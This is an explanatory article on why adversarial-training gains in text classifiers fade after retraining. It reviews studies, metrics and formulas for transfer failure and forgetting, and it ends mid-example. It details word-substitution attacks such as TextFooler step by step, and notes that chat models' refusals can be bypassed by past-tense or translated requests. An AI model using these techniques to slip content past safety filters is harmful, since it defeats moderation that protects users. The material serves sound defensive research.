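# Why adversarial training gains in text classifiers erode when models are retrained on new data

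## Adversarial training in text classifiers and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a piece of text. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, social platforms use them to find hate speech, and AI companies use them to screen what people type into chatbots. People who want to get a message past a classifier have a reason to reword it until the classifier makes a mistake. If the reworded text's true label hasn't changed, researchers call it an adversarial example. Developers usually counter these attacks with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still labels text correctly under attack.

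Operators often retrain text classifiers on newer text. Spammers move to new topics and slang changes, so a filter trained last year starts to miss messages it should catch. Each retraining produces a new snapshot (a fixed version of the model's weights), and robustness results for the old snapshot may not hold for the new one.

Most text classifiers begin as language models. Developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words (pretraining), then train it further on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) give a typical recipe in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They replaced the network's last layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, with a classification head, a small layer that scores each label. They then trained for three passes over 20,000 labelled examples, with a very small step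 size that shrank to zero. Even their smallest model, with 7.6 million weights, classified 98% of emails correctly as spam or not spam.

The classification head starts with random weights, which affect robustness. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier version of the work, Howe, Zajac and colleagues varied the random seed for the head and the pretraining checkpoint from which fine-tuning began. Robustness varied at least as much as it did across a tenfold change in model size, and the checkpoint accounted for more of the variation than the seed.

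### A word-substitution attack, step by step

Attackers can alter characters, words or whole sentences. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports attacks at each of these levels against six spam filters. Much of the research on adversarial training concerns word-level attacks. A standard one is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It works without access to the model's weights, using only the label and confidence score that the classifier returns for each text.

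TextFooler starts by ranking the words. It deletes each word $w$ from the text $X$ in turn and records how far the classifier's score for the correct label $Y$ falls:

$$I(w) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w)$$

If deleting a word flips the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance score. It then drops stop words such as "the" and works down the list from the most important word. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms whose word vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the version before the swap using a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. It discards candidates that change the meaning too much. If any remaining candidate flips the label, the attack chooses the one that stays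 closest to the original meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves to the next word.

Jin and colleagues print the sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive" with its altered version. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a score of 0.90. Removing "expressive" lowers the score to 0.55, so that word has an importance of 0.35. "Faces" comes next with 0.12, and "animated" and "computer" barely matter. The candidates to replace "expressive" include "affective" and "diction". The sentence check rejects "diction", which the attack chooses when that check is switched off. "Affective" lowers the score to 0.60, which is still positive, so the attack keeps it and moves on to "faces". Changing "faces" to "face" lowers the score to 0.46, which flips the label to negative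 and ends the search with "their computer animated face are very affective". The new sentence is ungrammatical, but a reader would still take it as praise.

This procedure cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews, changing about one word in six. On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%. The ranking step accounts for most of the drop, since accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues picked the words at random instead. They also asked people to label original and altered reviews, and the two sets of labels agreed 92% of the time. In the other 8%, some attacks counted as successful may have changed the review's meaning.

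### Measures of robustness

Three easily confused measures describe how a classifier performs under attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of those correctly classified texts that an attack turns into errors. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker tries to alter each one.

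Take 1,000 test messages and a clean accuracy of 90%. The attacker has 900 correct answers to overturn and, with an attack success rate of 40%, overturns 360 of them. That leaves 540 correct answers out of 1,000, an accuracy under attack of 54%. In general:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Howe and colleagues count only texts that the model classified correctly beforehand, because an error on any other text might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) instead divides by the whole test set, which would lower the 40% above to 36% for the same model.

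Retraining can also improve one measure while worsening another. If clean accuracy drops to 80% and the attack success rate falls to 35%, accuracy under attack is 52%, two points lower than before. Someone who reports only the attack success rate would report an improvement.

All of these figures depend on the attack used and its budget. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers and returns one of the answers. TextFooler overturned 30.6% of Jev's correct decisions about the sentiment of film reviews and 11.3% of those about spam text messages. Charmer, a newer attack that makes small changes to characters, overturned 94.9% and 83.5%. Charmer needs nearly 5,800 queries per text, against about 330 for TextFooler, but an operator who tested only with TextFooler, which dates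 from 2019, would greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

Lan and colleagues then applied a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if two other language models can still recover the original label from the altered text. With all the attacks combined, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 70.4% on the film reviews and from 83.5% to 54.6% on the text messages. The samples are small (just under 100 decisions per task), but the stricter figures are probably the fairest brief estimate of how vulnerable text classifiers were in late 2026.

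The same caution applies to *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026). In the best case, its attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack cut it to 27.6%. But the newer attack also changed nearly twice as many words and set no limit on how much the meaning could change.

### The training objective and its practical forms

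Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average error on the training texts. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average error after an attacker has done their worst to each text:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(f_{\theta}(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $f_{\theta}$ is the classifier with those weights. A text $x$ and its correct label $y$ are drawn from $D$, the distribution of labelled data. $A(x)$ is the set of allowed edits of $x$, such as all versions with some words replaced by synonyms. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct label. The inner maximum selects the edit $x'$ with the highest loss, the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the data, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to make the average as small as possible.

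The formula suggests why the gains are fragile. It covers only the model's behaviour on texts from $D$ under edits from $A(x)$, and it does not limit how later training can change the resulting $\theta$.

Developers have to approximate the inner maximum for text because a sentence has too many possible versions to check them all. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ substitutes for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. With 50 substitutes per word, the four content words of the example sentence allow about 6.8 million versions, and a 20-word review allows more than $10^{34}$.

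The simplest approximation of adversarial training is to attack a trained model once, add the resulting adversarial examples to the training set, and train a new model on the whole. In 2019, Jin and colleagues published one of the early demonstrations that this works on text. They added altered film reviews that had fooled BERT to the original training data, trained BERT from scratch on the expanded set, and ran TextFooler against the result. Retraining improved robustness slightly. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

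Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, got similar results from a fixed batch of adversarial examples. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 3.0% to 9.0% on one set of film reviews and from 1.6% to 3.1% on another. They attribute this to the size of the search space, because any fixed batch covers only a small part of it. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested a detector of AI-written text trained on pairs of original and altered texts. The detector handled simple character changes well, but at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it caught only about half of the paraphrased AI texts.

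A more demanding approach generates new attacks as training proceeds. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. Their attacks append a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the text instead of swapping synonyms, so their figures cannot be compared with those for TextFooler. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds took it below 5%. The protection did not reliably extend to attacks that put the string at the start of the text instead of the end, at any model size.

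Word-substitution attacks are slow to regenerate, so *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) introduced A2T, an attack designed to be fast enough to run inside the training loop.

The third approach adds a small disturbance directly to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in a language model, instead of searching for words. In the version that Altinisik and colleagues tested, the disturbance starts as random noise, moves three steps in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks back whenever it exceeds a fixed size. The model then trains on both the clean and the disturbed embeddings.

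Altinisik and colleagues compared the approaches on BERT using long IMDB film reviews and averaged the results over four word-level attacks. They calculated the attack success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of samples.

| Training method | Training time (minutes) | Average attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79 | 63.8% | 93.5% |
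| Paraphrases added beforehand (back-translation) | 211 | 41.6% | 93.4% |
| Attacks regenerated during training (A2T) | 1,601 | 59.5% | 92.6% |
| Attacks regenerated during training (BERT-Attack) | 1,495 | 52.6% | 92.6% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 158 | 66.2% | 93.8% |

Regenerating word attacks took about twenty times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and lowered clean accuracy by almost a point. Disturbing the embeddings took little compute and slightly raised clean accuracy, but on these reviews it left the model no more robust than before. Altinisik and colleagues explain that real attacks change words, so only training on changed words can match the attack. Back-translation, in which a program translates each review into another language and back, gave the best result. The researchers attribute this to the length of the reviews, which leaves room for varied paraphrases, and on short reviews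 the advantage over A2T disappeared. These paraphrases are not aimed at the model's weaknesses, so the result provides little evidence about a fixed batch of true adversarial examples.

The averages also hide opposite results for two attacks on the IMDB reviews. Training with A2T lowered A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 51.1% but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 86.5%. Resistance to A2T did not carry over to TextFooler, even though both attacks replace words with near-synonyms.

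### Why stored attacks flatter a new model

Reusing adversarial examples from an earlier test avoids the many queries a new attack takes, but it can overstate the next model's robustness. Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The second model scored 45.4% on the stored adversarial texts but 3.5% under a new attack run directly against it. On IMDB reviews the gap was wider, at 76.6% against 1.6%.

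TextFooler stops at the first edit that flips the label, so a stored example tends to sit just across the decision boundary of the model it was made for. Retraining with a new seed moves the boundary slightly and puts many of those examples back on the correct side, even without any attempt to make the model more robust. Equally good attacks on the new model lie close by, but the stored set does not contain them. Because any retraining moves the boundary, an operator who tests a retrained classifier on last year's attacks will tend to see an improvement even if the classifier is no more robust.

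Reused adversarial examples can still fool a model. The attack in *SEP-Attack* (2026), which relies on examples carrying over from other models, overturned 65.0% of the correct answers that the language model Llama-3-8B gave on Yelp reviews. An operator can therefore trust a low score on stored attacks as a sign of vulnerability, but a high score is only weak evidence of robustness. Lan and colleagues found that Charmer texts made against Jev succeeded 93.1% of the time on Jev and between 12.9% and 28.2% of the time on five other models. They did not run new attacks against those five, so the gap does not show that the five are safer.

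### Kinds of retraining and kinds of change

"Retraining" covers several procedures that differ greatly in what they do with the old weights. An operator might adversarially train a spam filter in January and have a new set of labelled messages by June.

The operator could train from scratch on pooled data by fine-tuning the original pretrained model on the January and June messages together. This discards the January weights and whatever robustness they held. If the pool includes January's adversarial examples, the new model trains on attacks generated against a snapshot no longer in use.

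Continued training on new data only takes less compute. It starts from the January weights and updates them on the June messages, so the model is robust at first, but ordinary training on June's clean text does nothing to preserve that robustness. Each round of Howe and colleagues' procedure also continues from existing weights, but it mixes in older clean and attacked texts. The operator could repeat adversarial training at every update, which would take roughly the compute shown in the table above.

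Another option is to freeze the January weights and train a small adapter, a set of added weights that adjusts the model's internal signals. Removing the adapter restores the January model exactly. While it is attached, however, the model's predictions depend on both the old and new weights, so freezing the old ones does not guarantee that the combination is robust.

Finally, the operator may swap in a newer base language model while keeping the same classification head, or the same written instructions and threshold. The unchanged classifier then receives a different internal representation of every message. If a vendor supplies the base model, this can happen without the operator training anything.

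Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used or trained on. In the notation above, $D$ becomes a different distribution $D'$. Often only the mix of texts changes, as when spammers move from pills to cryptocurrency. In concept drift, the correct label for the same text changes, for example when a harmless word becomes a slur. This is a particular problem for adversarial training because stored adversarial examples keep their old labels. If a model trains on them after the word's meaning has changed, it learns to keep predicting the outdated label when the text is adversarially altered.

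Low robustness after an update can have two causes. Suppose the January snapshot keeps 70% accuracy under a fresh attack on January messages but only 35% on June messages. This gap is transfer failure, meaning the model's robustness did not extend to the new data even before retraining. If the June snapshot then scores 50% when the same attack is run afresh against it on the January messages, the 20-point drop from 70% is robustness forgetting, a loss caused by the later training. An operator who attacks only the June snapshot, and only on June messages, cannot tell the two apart.

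## Robustness learned on one data set does not cover another

An adversarially trained classifier can be easy to attack on new data even before anyone retrains it, because the adversarial examples it learned from depend on the original training texts and the model's weights at the time. An attack creates each example by editing a training text until the current model misclassifies it.

Suppose January's spam is mostly about pills. TextFooler might turn "cheap pills delivered overnight" into "inexpensive tablets delivered overnight", and adversarial training would teach the filter that both are spam. By June the spammers are writing "claim your free airdrop before your wallet expires". An attacker would now replace "airdrop" and "wallet", and the filter has never trained on substitutes for either. Some protection may still carry over, because both kinds of spam use words like "free" and the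 filter may have learned to handle synonyms for them in January.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why developers can only approximate the average worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise. The attack used in training may miss the worst edit of a text, and the training set is only a sample from the data distribution. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on the first problem and neglected the second. As evidence, they point to chat models that refuse a harmful request under an elaborate attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language.

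They also prove a limit on how far the worst-case loss can differ between the true distribution and an artificial imitation of it. The same argument works for any two distributions. If the loss simply counts errors (1 when the classifier is wrong after the attack, 0 when it is right), then for any fixed weights:

$$\big|R_{D'}(\theta)-R_D(\theta)\big|\le \mathrm{TV}(D,D')$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any one set of labelled texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common. If 10% of June's messages are on a new topic and the rest come from the same distribution as January's, accuracy under attack can fall by at most 10 points. If every June message is new, the limit is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Robustness may still carry over, but only an experiment can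 show how much.

Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a chat model from Meta, to refuse varied prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. They used a second language model to write the prompts, and perturbed the prompts' embeddings during training. An attack that writes prompts in the same way succeeded 54% of the time when the training data had one prompt per harmful behaviour, and 22% of the time when it had 16.

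Varied prompts alone were not enough. When Hu and colleagues left out the disturbed embeddings, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random changes to a prompt, succeeded on 88% of behaviours. When they disturbed the embeddings but used a fixed set of prompts, Best-of-N never succeeded, but the prompt-writing attack succeeded on 88%. When they used both varied prompts and disturbed embeddings, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 36% of behaviours.

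Some of this improvement may be specific to prompts from one language model, which wrote both the training prompts and the prompts for the strongest attack. The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, though, because training on 16 prompts per behaviour that rarely worked as attacks left the model less robust than training on a single effective one. These are chat models that learn to refuse, so the figures don't transfer directly to classifiers, but the argument about coverage applies to both.

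### Hate speech classifiers attacked on other tweets

For text classifiers, the study closest to the question is *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, by Omar and Mohaisen (2022). They used three publicly available models: a BERT model trained to detect hate speech, a model for offensive tweets built on RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT), and a hate speech model they call CNERG. Their data came from three data sets in TweetEval, a benchmark of labelled tweets: Irony (2,862 training tweets), Hate (9,000), and Offensive (11,916).

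Omar and Mohaisen measured each model's clean accuracy on each data set, then attacked the models using 200 adversarial examples per run. The attack they describe follows TextFooler. They then added adversarial examples made from Irony to the training data and retrained all three models. Finally, they attacked the retrained models on Hate and Offensive.

| Data set | Model | Clean accuracy at the start | Accuracy under attack at the start | Accuracy under attack after adversarial training on Irony |
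|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | BERT | 92.63% | 12.67% | 78.35% |
| Irony | RoBERTa | 87.39% | 14.94% | 70.11% |
| Irony | CNERG | 79.17% | 11.00% | 62.98% |
| Hate | BERT | 89.12% | 13.36% | 21.67% |
| Hate | RoBERTa | 86.98% | 11.98% | 18.89% |
| Hate | CNERG | 74.34% | 11.86% | 17.45% |
| Offensive | BERT | 90.57% | 7.98% | 16.65% |
| Offensive | RoBERTa | 88.00% | 6.84% | 12.92% |
| Offensive | CNERG | 81.98% | 4.58% | 11.83% |

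Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 52 to 66 percentage points on Irony, but only by 6 to 9 points on Hate and Offensive. For each model, the gain on the other two data sets was between 11% and 14% of its gain on Irony. With 200 examples per run, chance could easily move a single difference by three or four points, but all six of the smaller changes were increases.

Omar and Mohaisen conclude that adversarial examples make only the current snapshot of a model robust. They explain that training on new data shifts the model's weights and so undoes some of what it learned from the adversarial examples. That may well be true, but their experiment did not test it. After adversarial training on Irony, the models' weights stayed the same while Omar and Mohaisen attacked them on Hate and Offensive. To show forgetting, they would have had to train the models further on one of those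 data sets and then attack them on Irony again, and they report no such attack.

The Hate figures are also evidence against forgetting. BERT's accuracy under attack on Hate rose from 13.36% to 21.67%, so it had no earlier robustness there to lose. The low scores show that most of the robustness the models gained on Irony did not transfer to the other tweets.

Even as evidence of transfer failure, the experiment is flawed, because moving from Irony to Hate changes the task as well as the tweets. Omar and Mohaisen treat all three data sets as hate speech data and score hate speech classifiers on irony labels, but those labels record whether a tweet is ironic, not whether it is hateful. A tweet that says "great, another Monday" is ironic and harmless. By contrast, an operator who retrains a spam filter on newer spam would normally change only the messages.

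Clean accuracy matters here because the task changed, but Omar and Mohaisen don't report it for Hate and Offensive after the adversarial training. If BERT kept its 89.12% clean accuracy on Hate, its 21.67% accuracy under attack implies an attack success rate of 76%, down from 85% at the start. If training on irony labels had cut its clean accuracy to 50%, the same 21.67% would imply a rate of 57%. The model would then be much harder to attack on Hate but also much worse at recognising hate speech.

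The Irony gain may also be overstated. Omar and Mohaisen write that they split their adversarial examples into a training set and a held-out test set. If the test examples came from attacks on the original models, then 78.35% is a score on stored attacks. Si and colleagues showed that such scores can rise by tens of points without any gain in robustness. When Jin and colleagues ran a fresh attack on a model adversarially trained on film reviews, they measured a gain of only seven points. Stored examples could also explain the small gains on Hate and Offensive.

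It is also unclear whether Omar and Mohaisen used one attack throughout. Besides TextFooler, they mention a gradient-based method and a network that generates altered sentences. The contrast between Irony and the other data sets is large enough that it is probably real despite these problems, but the exact share of robustness that carried over is uncertain.

### A formula for robustness forgetting

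Omar and Mohaisen do propose a formula for the damage that retraining causes. Here $D$ is the old data, $D'$ is the new data, $\theta'$ is the model's weights after retraining, and $\delta$ is the adversarial edit:

$$\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D'}L\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L\big(f_{\theta'}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

The formula's left-hand term is the loss on clean new data, and its right-hand term is the loss on attacked old data. Their difference therefore combines the effect of changing the data set with the effect of the attack. Both terms use the new weights, so the formula does not measure the model before retraining.

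Suppose a retrained filter has a loss of 0.2 on clean June messages and 1.5 on attacked January messages. The formula gives −1.3 whether the loss on attacked January messages was already 1.5 before retraining, in which case the filter has lost no robustness, or was 0.4, in which case it has lost most of it.

A measure of forgetting has to keep the data fixed and compare the two sets of weights:

$$\text{forgetting}=R_D(\theta')-R_D(\theta)$$

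This is the adversarial loss on the old data after retraining minus the adversarial loss on the same data before. A positive value means that the model lost robustness. Each term contains its own maximum over edits, so the tester has to run a fresh attack against each snapshot. Transfer failure has a matching formula that keeps the old weights and changes the data:

$$\text{transfer gap}=R_{D'}(\theta)-R_D(\theta)$$

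In the earlier spam filter example, the transfer gap was 35 points of accuracy under attack. Forgetting was 20 points, the drop from 70% to 50% on the January messages.

An operator should check clean accuracy before calling those 20 points a loss of robustness. Suppose the January filter had a clean accuracy of 90%, which makes its attack success rate 22%. If retraining cut its clean accuracy on January messages to 64% but left the attack success rate unchanged, accuracy under attack would still drop to 50%. The filter would be worse at recognising old spam, but attackers would find it no easier to overturn its remaining correct answers.

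An average can also hide losses on particular texts. If a retrained model resists attacks on 100 messages where the old one failed, but fails on 100 where the old one resisted them, measured forgetting is zero. A spammer who keeps resending one of those last 100 messages will now get through. The abstract of *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* reports that when developers update a model to make it more robust, attacks that used to fail on some inputs may begin to succeed.

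### How much robustness carries over in other studies

*Quantifying the Performance of Adversarial Training on Language Models with Distribution Shifts* (2022), a companion study, examines the same question in sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Its abstract reports, without giving figures, that two older kinds of network, WordCNN and LSTM, were more susceptible to changes over time than BERT. One possible reason for the difference is that BERT was pretrained on a wide range of text, while the older networks learn mostly from the task's own data.

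Omar and Mohaisen reprint two of the companion study's results for BERT. After adversarial training, its accuracy on new data was 15.75% for a set of film reviews and 19.88% for Yelp reviews. They conclude from these and the Hate and Offensive results that unfamiliar data weakens adversarial training in both tasks. But they give no sentiment figures from before adversarial training, so these low scores could be small gains, as the low scores on Hate were.

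The 2024 book chapter *Adapting to Change* covers spam detection with BERT, RoBERTa and CNERG models on three collections of messages: Enron emails, SMS texts, and Ling-Spam, which comes from a mailing list for linguists. The chapter's hypothesis is that adversarial training loses its benefits as models encounter newer kinds of data. Its abstract gives no accuracy figures and does not distinguish between applying a model to new data and training it on that data.

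Better measurements exist for image classifiers, and some suggest that robustness does carry over to new data. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained image classifiers on several domains and attacked them on a domain the models had not seen. In the PACS collection, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The attack changes each pixel by a tiny amount. The attack success rates below are calculated from the accuracies they report for their standard form of adversarial training.

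| Image collection | Clean accuracy, familiar → unseen domain | Accuracy under attack, familiar → unseen domain | Attack success rate, familiar → unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 18% → 25% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 27% → 35% |
| VLCS | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 26% → 32% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 26% → 86% |

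On the first three collections, the models lost 12 to 19 points of accuracy under attack on the unseen domain. Most of this loss came from lower clean accuracy, since the attack success rate rose by only six to eight points. Models with ordinary training scored below 1% under attack on the same unseen domains, so much of the benefit of adversarial training carried over. Almost none of the benefit carried over on TerraIncognita, which consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in different places.

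Alhamoud and colleagues found that a standard measure of image similarity between two domains did not correlate well with how much robustness carried over from one to the other. But models that were more robust on familiar domains tended to be more robust on unseen ones.

Robustness may carry over less in text than in images. A small change in brightness is the same kind of edit in a photograph and a sketch, but the synonyms available to an attacker depend on the words in the message. Alhamoud and colleagues also trained on several domains at once and kept the labels the same throughout. Omar and Mohaisen trained on a single small data set and then changed the labels, which made their experiment a much harsher test.

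*Kill two birds with one stone* reports a more favourable result for text. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained detectors of AI-written text on scientific abstracts and tested them on Wikipedia and Reddit texts. Their method is related to adversarial training, but it adds random noise to the embeddings instead of noise that targets the model's weaknesses, and it adjusts the amount of noise during training.

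On three unseen sets of text, the noise-trained detector averaged about 91% accuracy on unaltered text. It still scored about 91% after the researchers replaced a fifth of the words with synonyms, but only 69% after another language model paraphrased the AI-written texts. (Zhou and colleagues describe the scores under attack as accuracy in the body of their paper but label them differently in the table.) The detector's resistance to mild edits therefore carried over to new subjects, but its resistance to heavier rewriting largely did not. The synonym test is easy, however, because it changes a fixed share of the words without searching for the changes that would lower the score most.

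The same study shows why clean accuracy matters. An ordinary RoBERTa detector, trained on the same abstracts, scored about 53% on unaltered texts from the three unseen sets and about 57% when those texts were paraphrased. Guessing would give 50%. Anyone who saw only the second score might blame the paraphrasing for the poor result, but the detector was barely better than guessing on the unaltered texts.

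Adversarial training can improve a classifier's accuracy on unaltered text from a new data set. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* compares ordinary and adversarial training on pairs of data sets, such as training on IMDB film reviews and testing on Yelp. Training with the A2T attack raised accuracy on the other data set in six of eight cases. Training with a version of the attack that uses a language model to suggest replacement words tended to lower it. These accuracy scores don't show whether the classifier is harder to attack on the new data.

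### An experiment that separates the two effects

To measure transfer failure and forgetting together, a researcher needs two models trained on the old data that differ only in whether they had adversarial training. The researcher runs a fresh attack against each model on an old test set and a new one, continues training both models on clean new data, and then runs the attack again on the same test sets. The table shows invented accuracies under attack for the January and June spam filters.

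| Initial training | January messages, before retraining | January messages, after retraining | June messages, before retraining | June messages, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12% | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| Adversarial | 70% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Before retraining, adversarial training adds 58 points on the January messages and 25 on the June messages, so about 43% of the benefit carries over. After retraining, the adversarially trained filter loses 20 points on the January messages and the ordinary filter loses only one, so nearly all of the 20 points are robustness that adversarial training had added. On the June messages, the adversarially trained filter is still 25 points ahead of the ordinary filter after retraining.

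Without an ordinarily trained model for comparison, the researcher couldn't tell how much of the 35% on June messages came from adversarial training and how much the filter would have scored without it. Omar and Mohaisen included that comparison. If Irony stands for the old data and Hate for the new, they measured both kinds of model on both data sets before retraining. They did not measure either kind after retraining, so their results cannot show forgetting.

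Some data may be harder to defend, so a third model, adversarially trained on the new data from the start, would show how much robustness is possible there. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that changing the brightness curve of images, which leaves their content intact, can greatly alter how robust adversarially trained models become, even when they are trained and tested on images changed in the same way. If adversarial training on June messages only reaches 40%, a January filter that scores 35% on them has done well.

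Another useful control is to continue training a copy of the adversarially trained model on more clean January messages, for as many steps as the other copy trains on June messages. If both copies lose 20 points, the cause is further training without attacks. If only the June copy loses them, the cause is the new data. This comparison would test Omar and Mohaisen's explanation, which attributes the loss to the shift in the data.

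The old and new data should also use the same set of labels, and every attack should have the same rules and budget. The researcher should repeat the experiment with several random seeds and report clean accuracy beside every score under attack. A test set of 1,000 messages would help, because the standard error of a score near 50% is then about 1.6 points. With 200 messages it is about 3.5 points, which is too large to detect a small loss.

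No later study appears to have repeated Omar and Mohaisen's experiment with the missing attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) addresses a related question and reports that adapting a language model to a new task often makes it easier to attack, though less so for larger models. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested adversarially trained spam filters against kinds of attack left out of training, but they drew the training and test sets at random from the same pool of messages. That pool combines several older collections with messages from as late as 2024, so splitting it by year or source would provide the old and new data needed to repeat Omar and Mohaisen's experiment.

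## How training on clean data removes robustness

Transfer failure can leave a filter weak on June's messages, but it cannot explain why the filter would get worse on January's. That loss comes from the retraining itself. An operator who retrains on clean June messages minimises an ordinary average loss:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[L\big(f_{\theta}(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

The adversarial training objective averages the maximum loss over edits to each example, and clean training drops that maximum. Under adversarial training, a filter that relies heavily on one replaceable word has a high loss because the attack replaces the word. Clean training leaves the word in place, so relying on it is not penalized, and it lowers the loss if the word helps predict the label.

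Researchers describe this in terms of features, the properties of an input that a model uses to predict the label. *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool, 2023) distinguishes robust features, which resist attack, from non-robust ones. In spam, a request to send money to a stranger is a fairly robust feature because the scam depends on it. The word "free" is non-robust because a scammer can replace it with "complimentary".

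Fragile features can still be good evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a simple mathematical model to show that adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to some directions in the data that are useful for classifying unaltered inputs. An adversarially trained filter therefore relies less on some evidence that would help it classify clean messages, and retraining on clean data can lower the loss by restoring that reliance.

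### The effect of one training step

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. A training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient. Write $g$ for the gradient of the new clean loss, $h$ for the gradient of the old adversarial loss $R_D$, and $\eta$ for the step size. The step gives $\theta'=\theta-\eta g$, and a second-order Taylor expansion gives its effect on the old adversarial loss:

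$$R_D(\theta')-R_D(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,h\cdot g\;+\;\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,g^{\top}Hg$$

The left-hand side is the measure of forgetting from the previous section. On the right, $h\cdot g$ is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $R_D$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

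If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive, and a small step on clean June messages also makes the filter harder to attack on January messages. If they conflict, the inner product is negative, and even a tiny step makes the filter easier to attack. The inner product is zero when the gradients are orthogonal, or when adversarial training has reached a minimum of $R_D$, where $h$ is zero.

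At such a minimum, the curvature term determines how the old adversarial loss changes. This term cannot be negative there, so to this order of approximation retraining can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. The increase is small if the weights move in flat directions and large if they move in sharply curved ones. Halving the step size cuts the curvature term to a quarter, but retraining takes many steps, and if they continue in the same direction, the increase depends on the total distance the weights move.

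The expansion holds each text's worst edit fixed. After the training step, an attacker can search again and may find a more damaging edit, so the true worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on the old edit. A tester who reuses stored attacks misses any additional loss from new edits.

### A two-feature spam filter

Suppose a filter uses only two features. Feature 1 measures how strongly a message asks for money, which the attacker cannot alter. Feature 2 is 1 if the message contains "free" and −1 if it doesn't, and the attacker can flip it from 1 to −1 by choosing another word. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The total for a spam message is its margin, and the filter catches the message if the margin is positive.

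Adversarial training gave the filter weights of 2 on feature 1 and 0.2 on feature 2. An old spam message with features (0.5, 1) has a margin of 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. After the attacker removes "free", the margin is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the filter still catches it.

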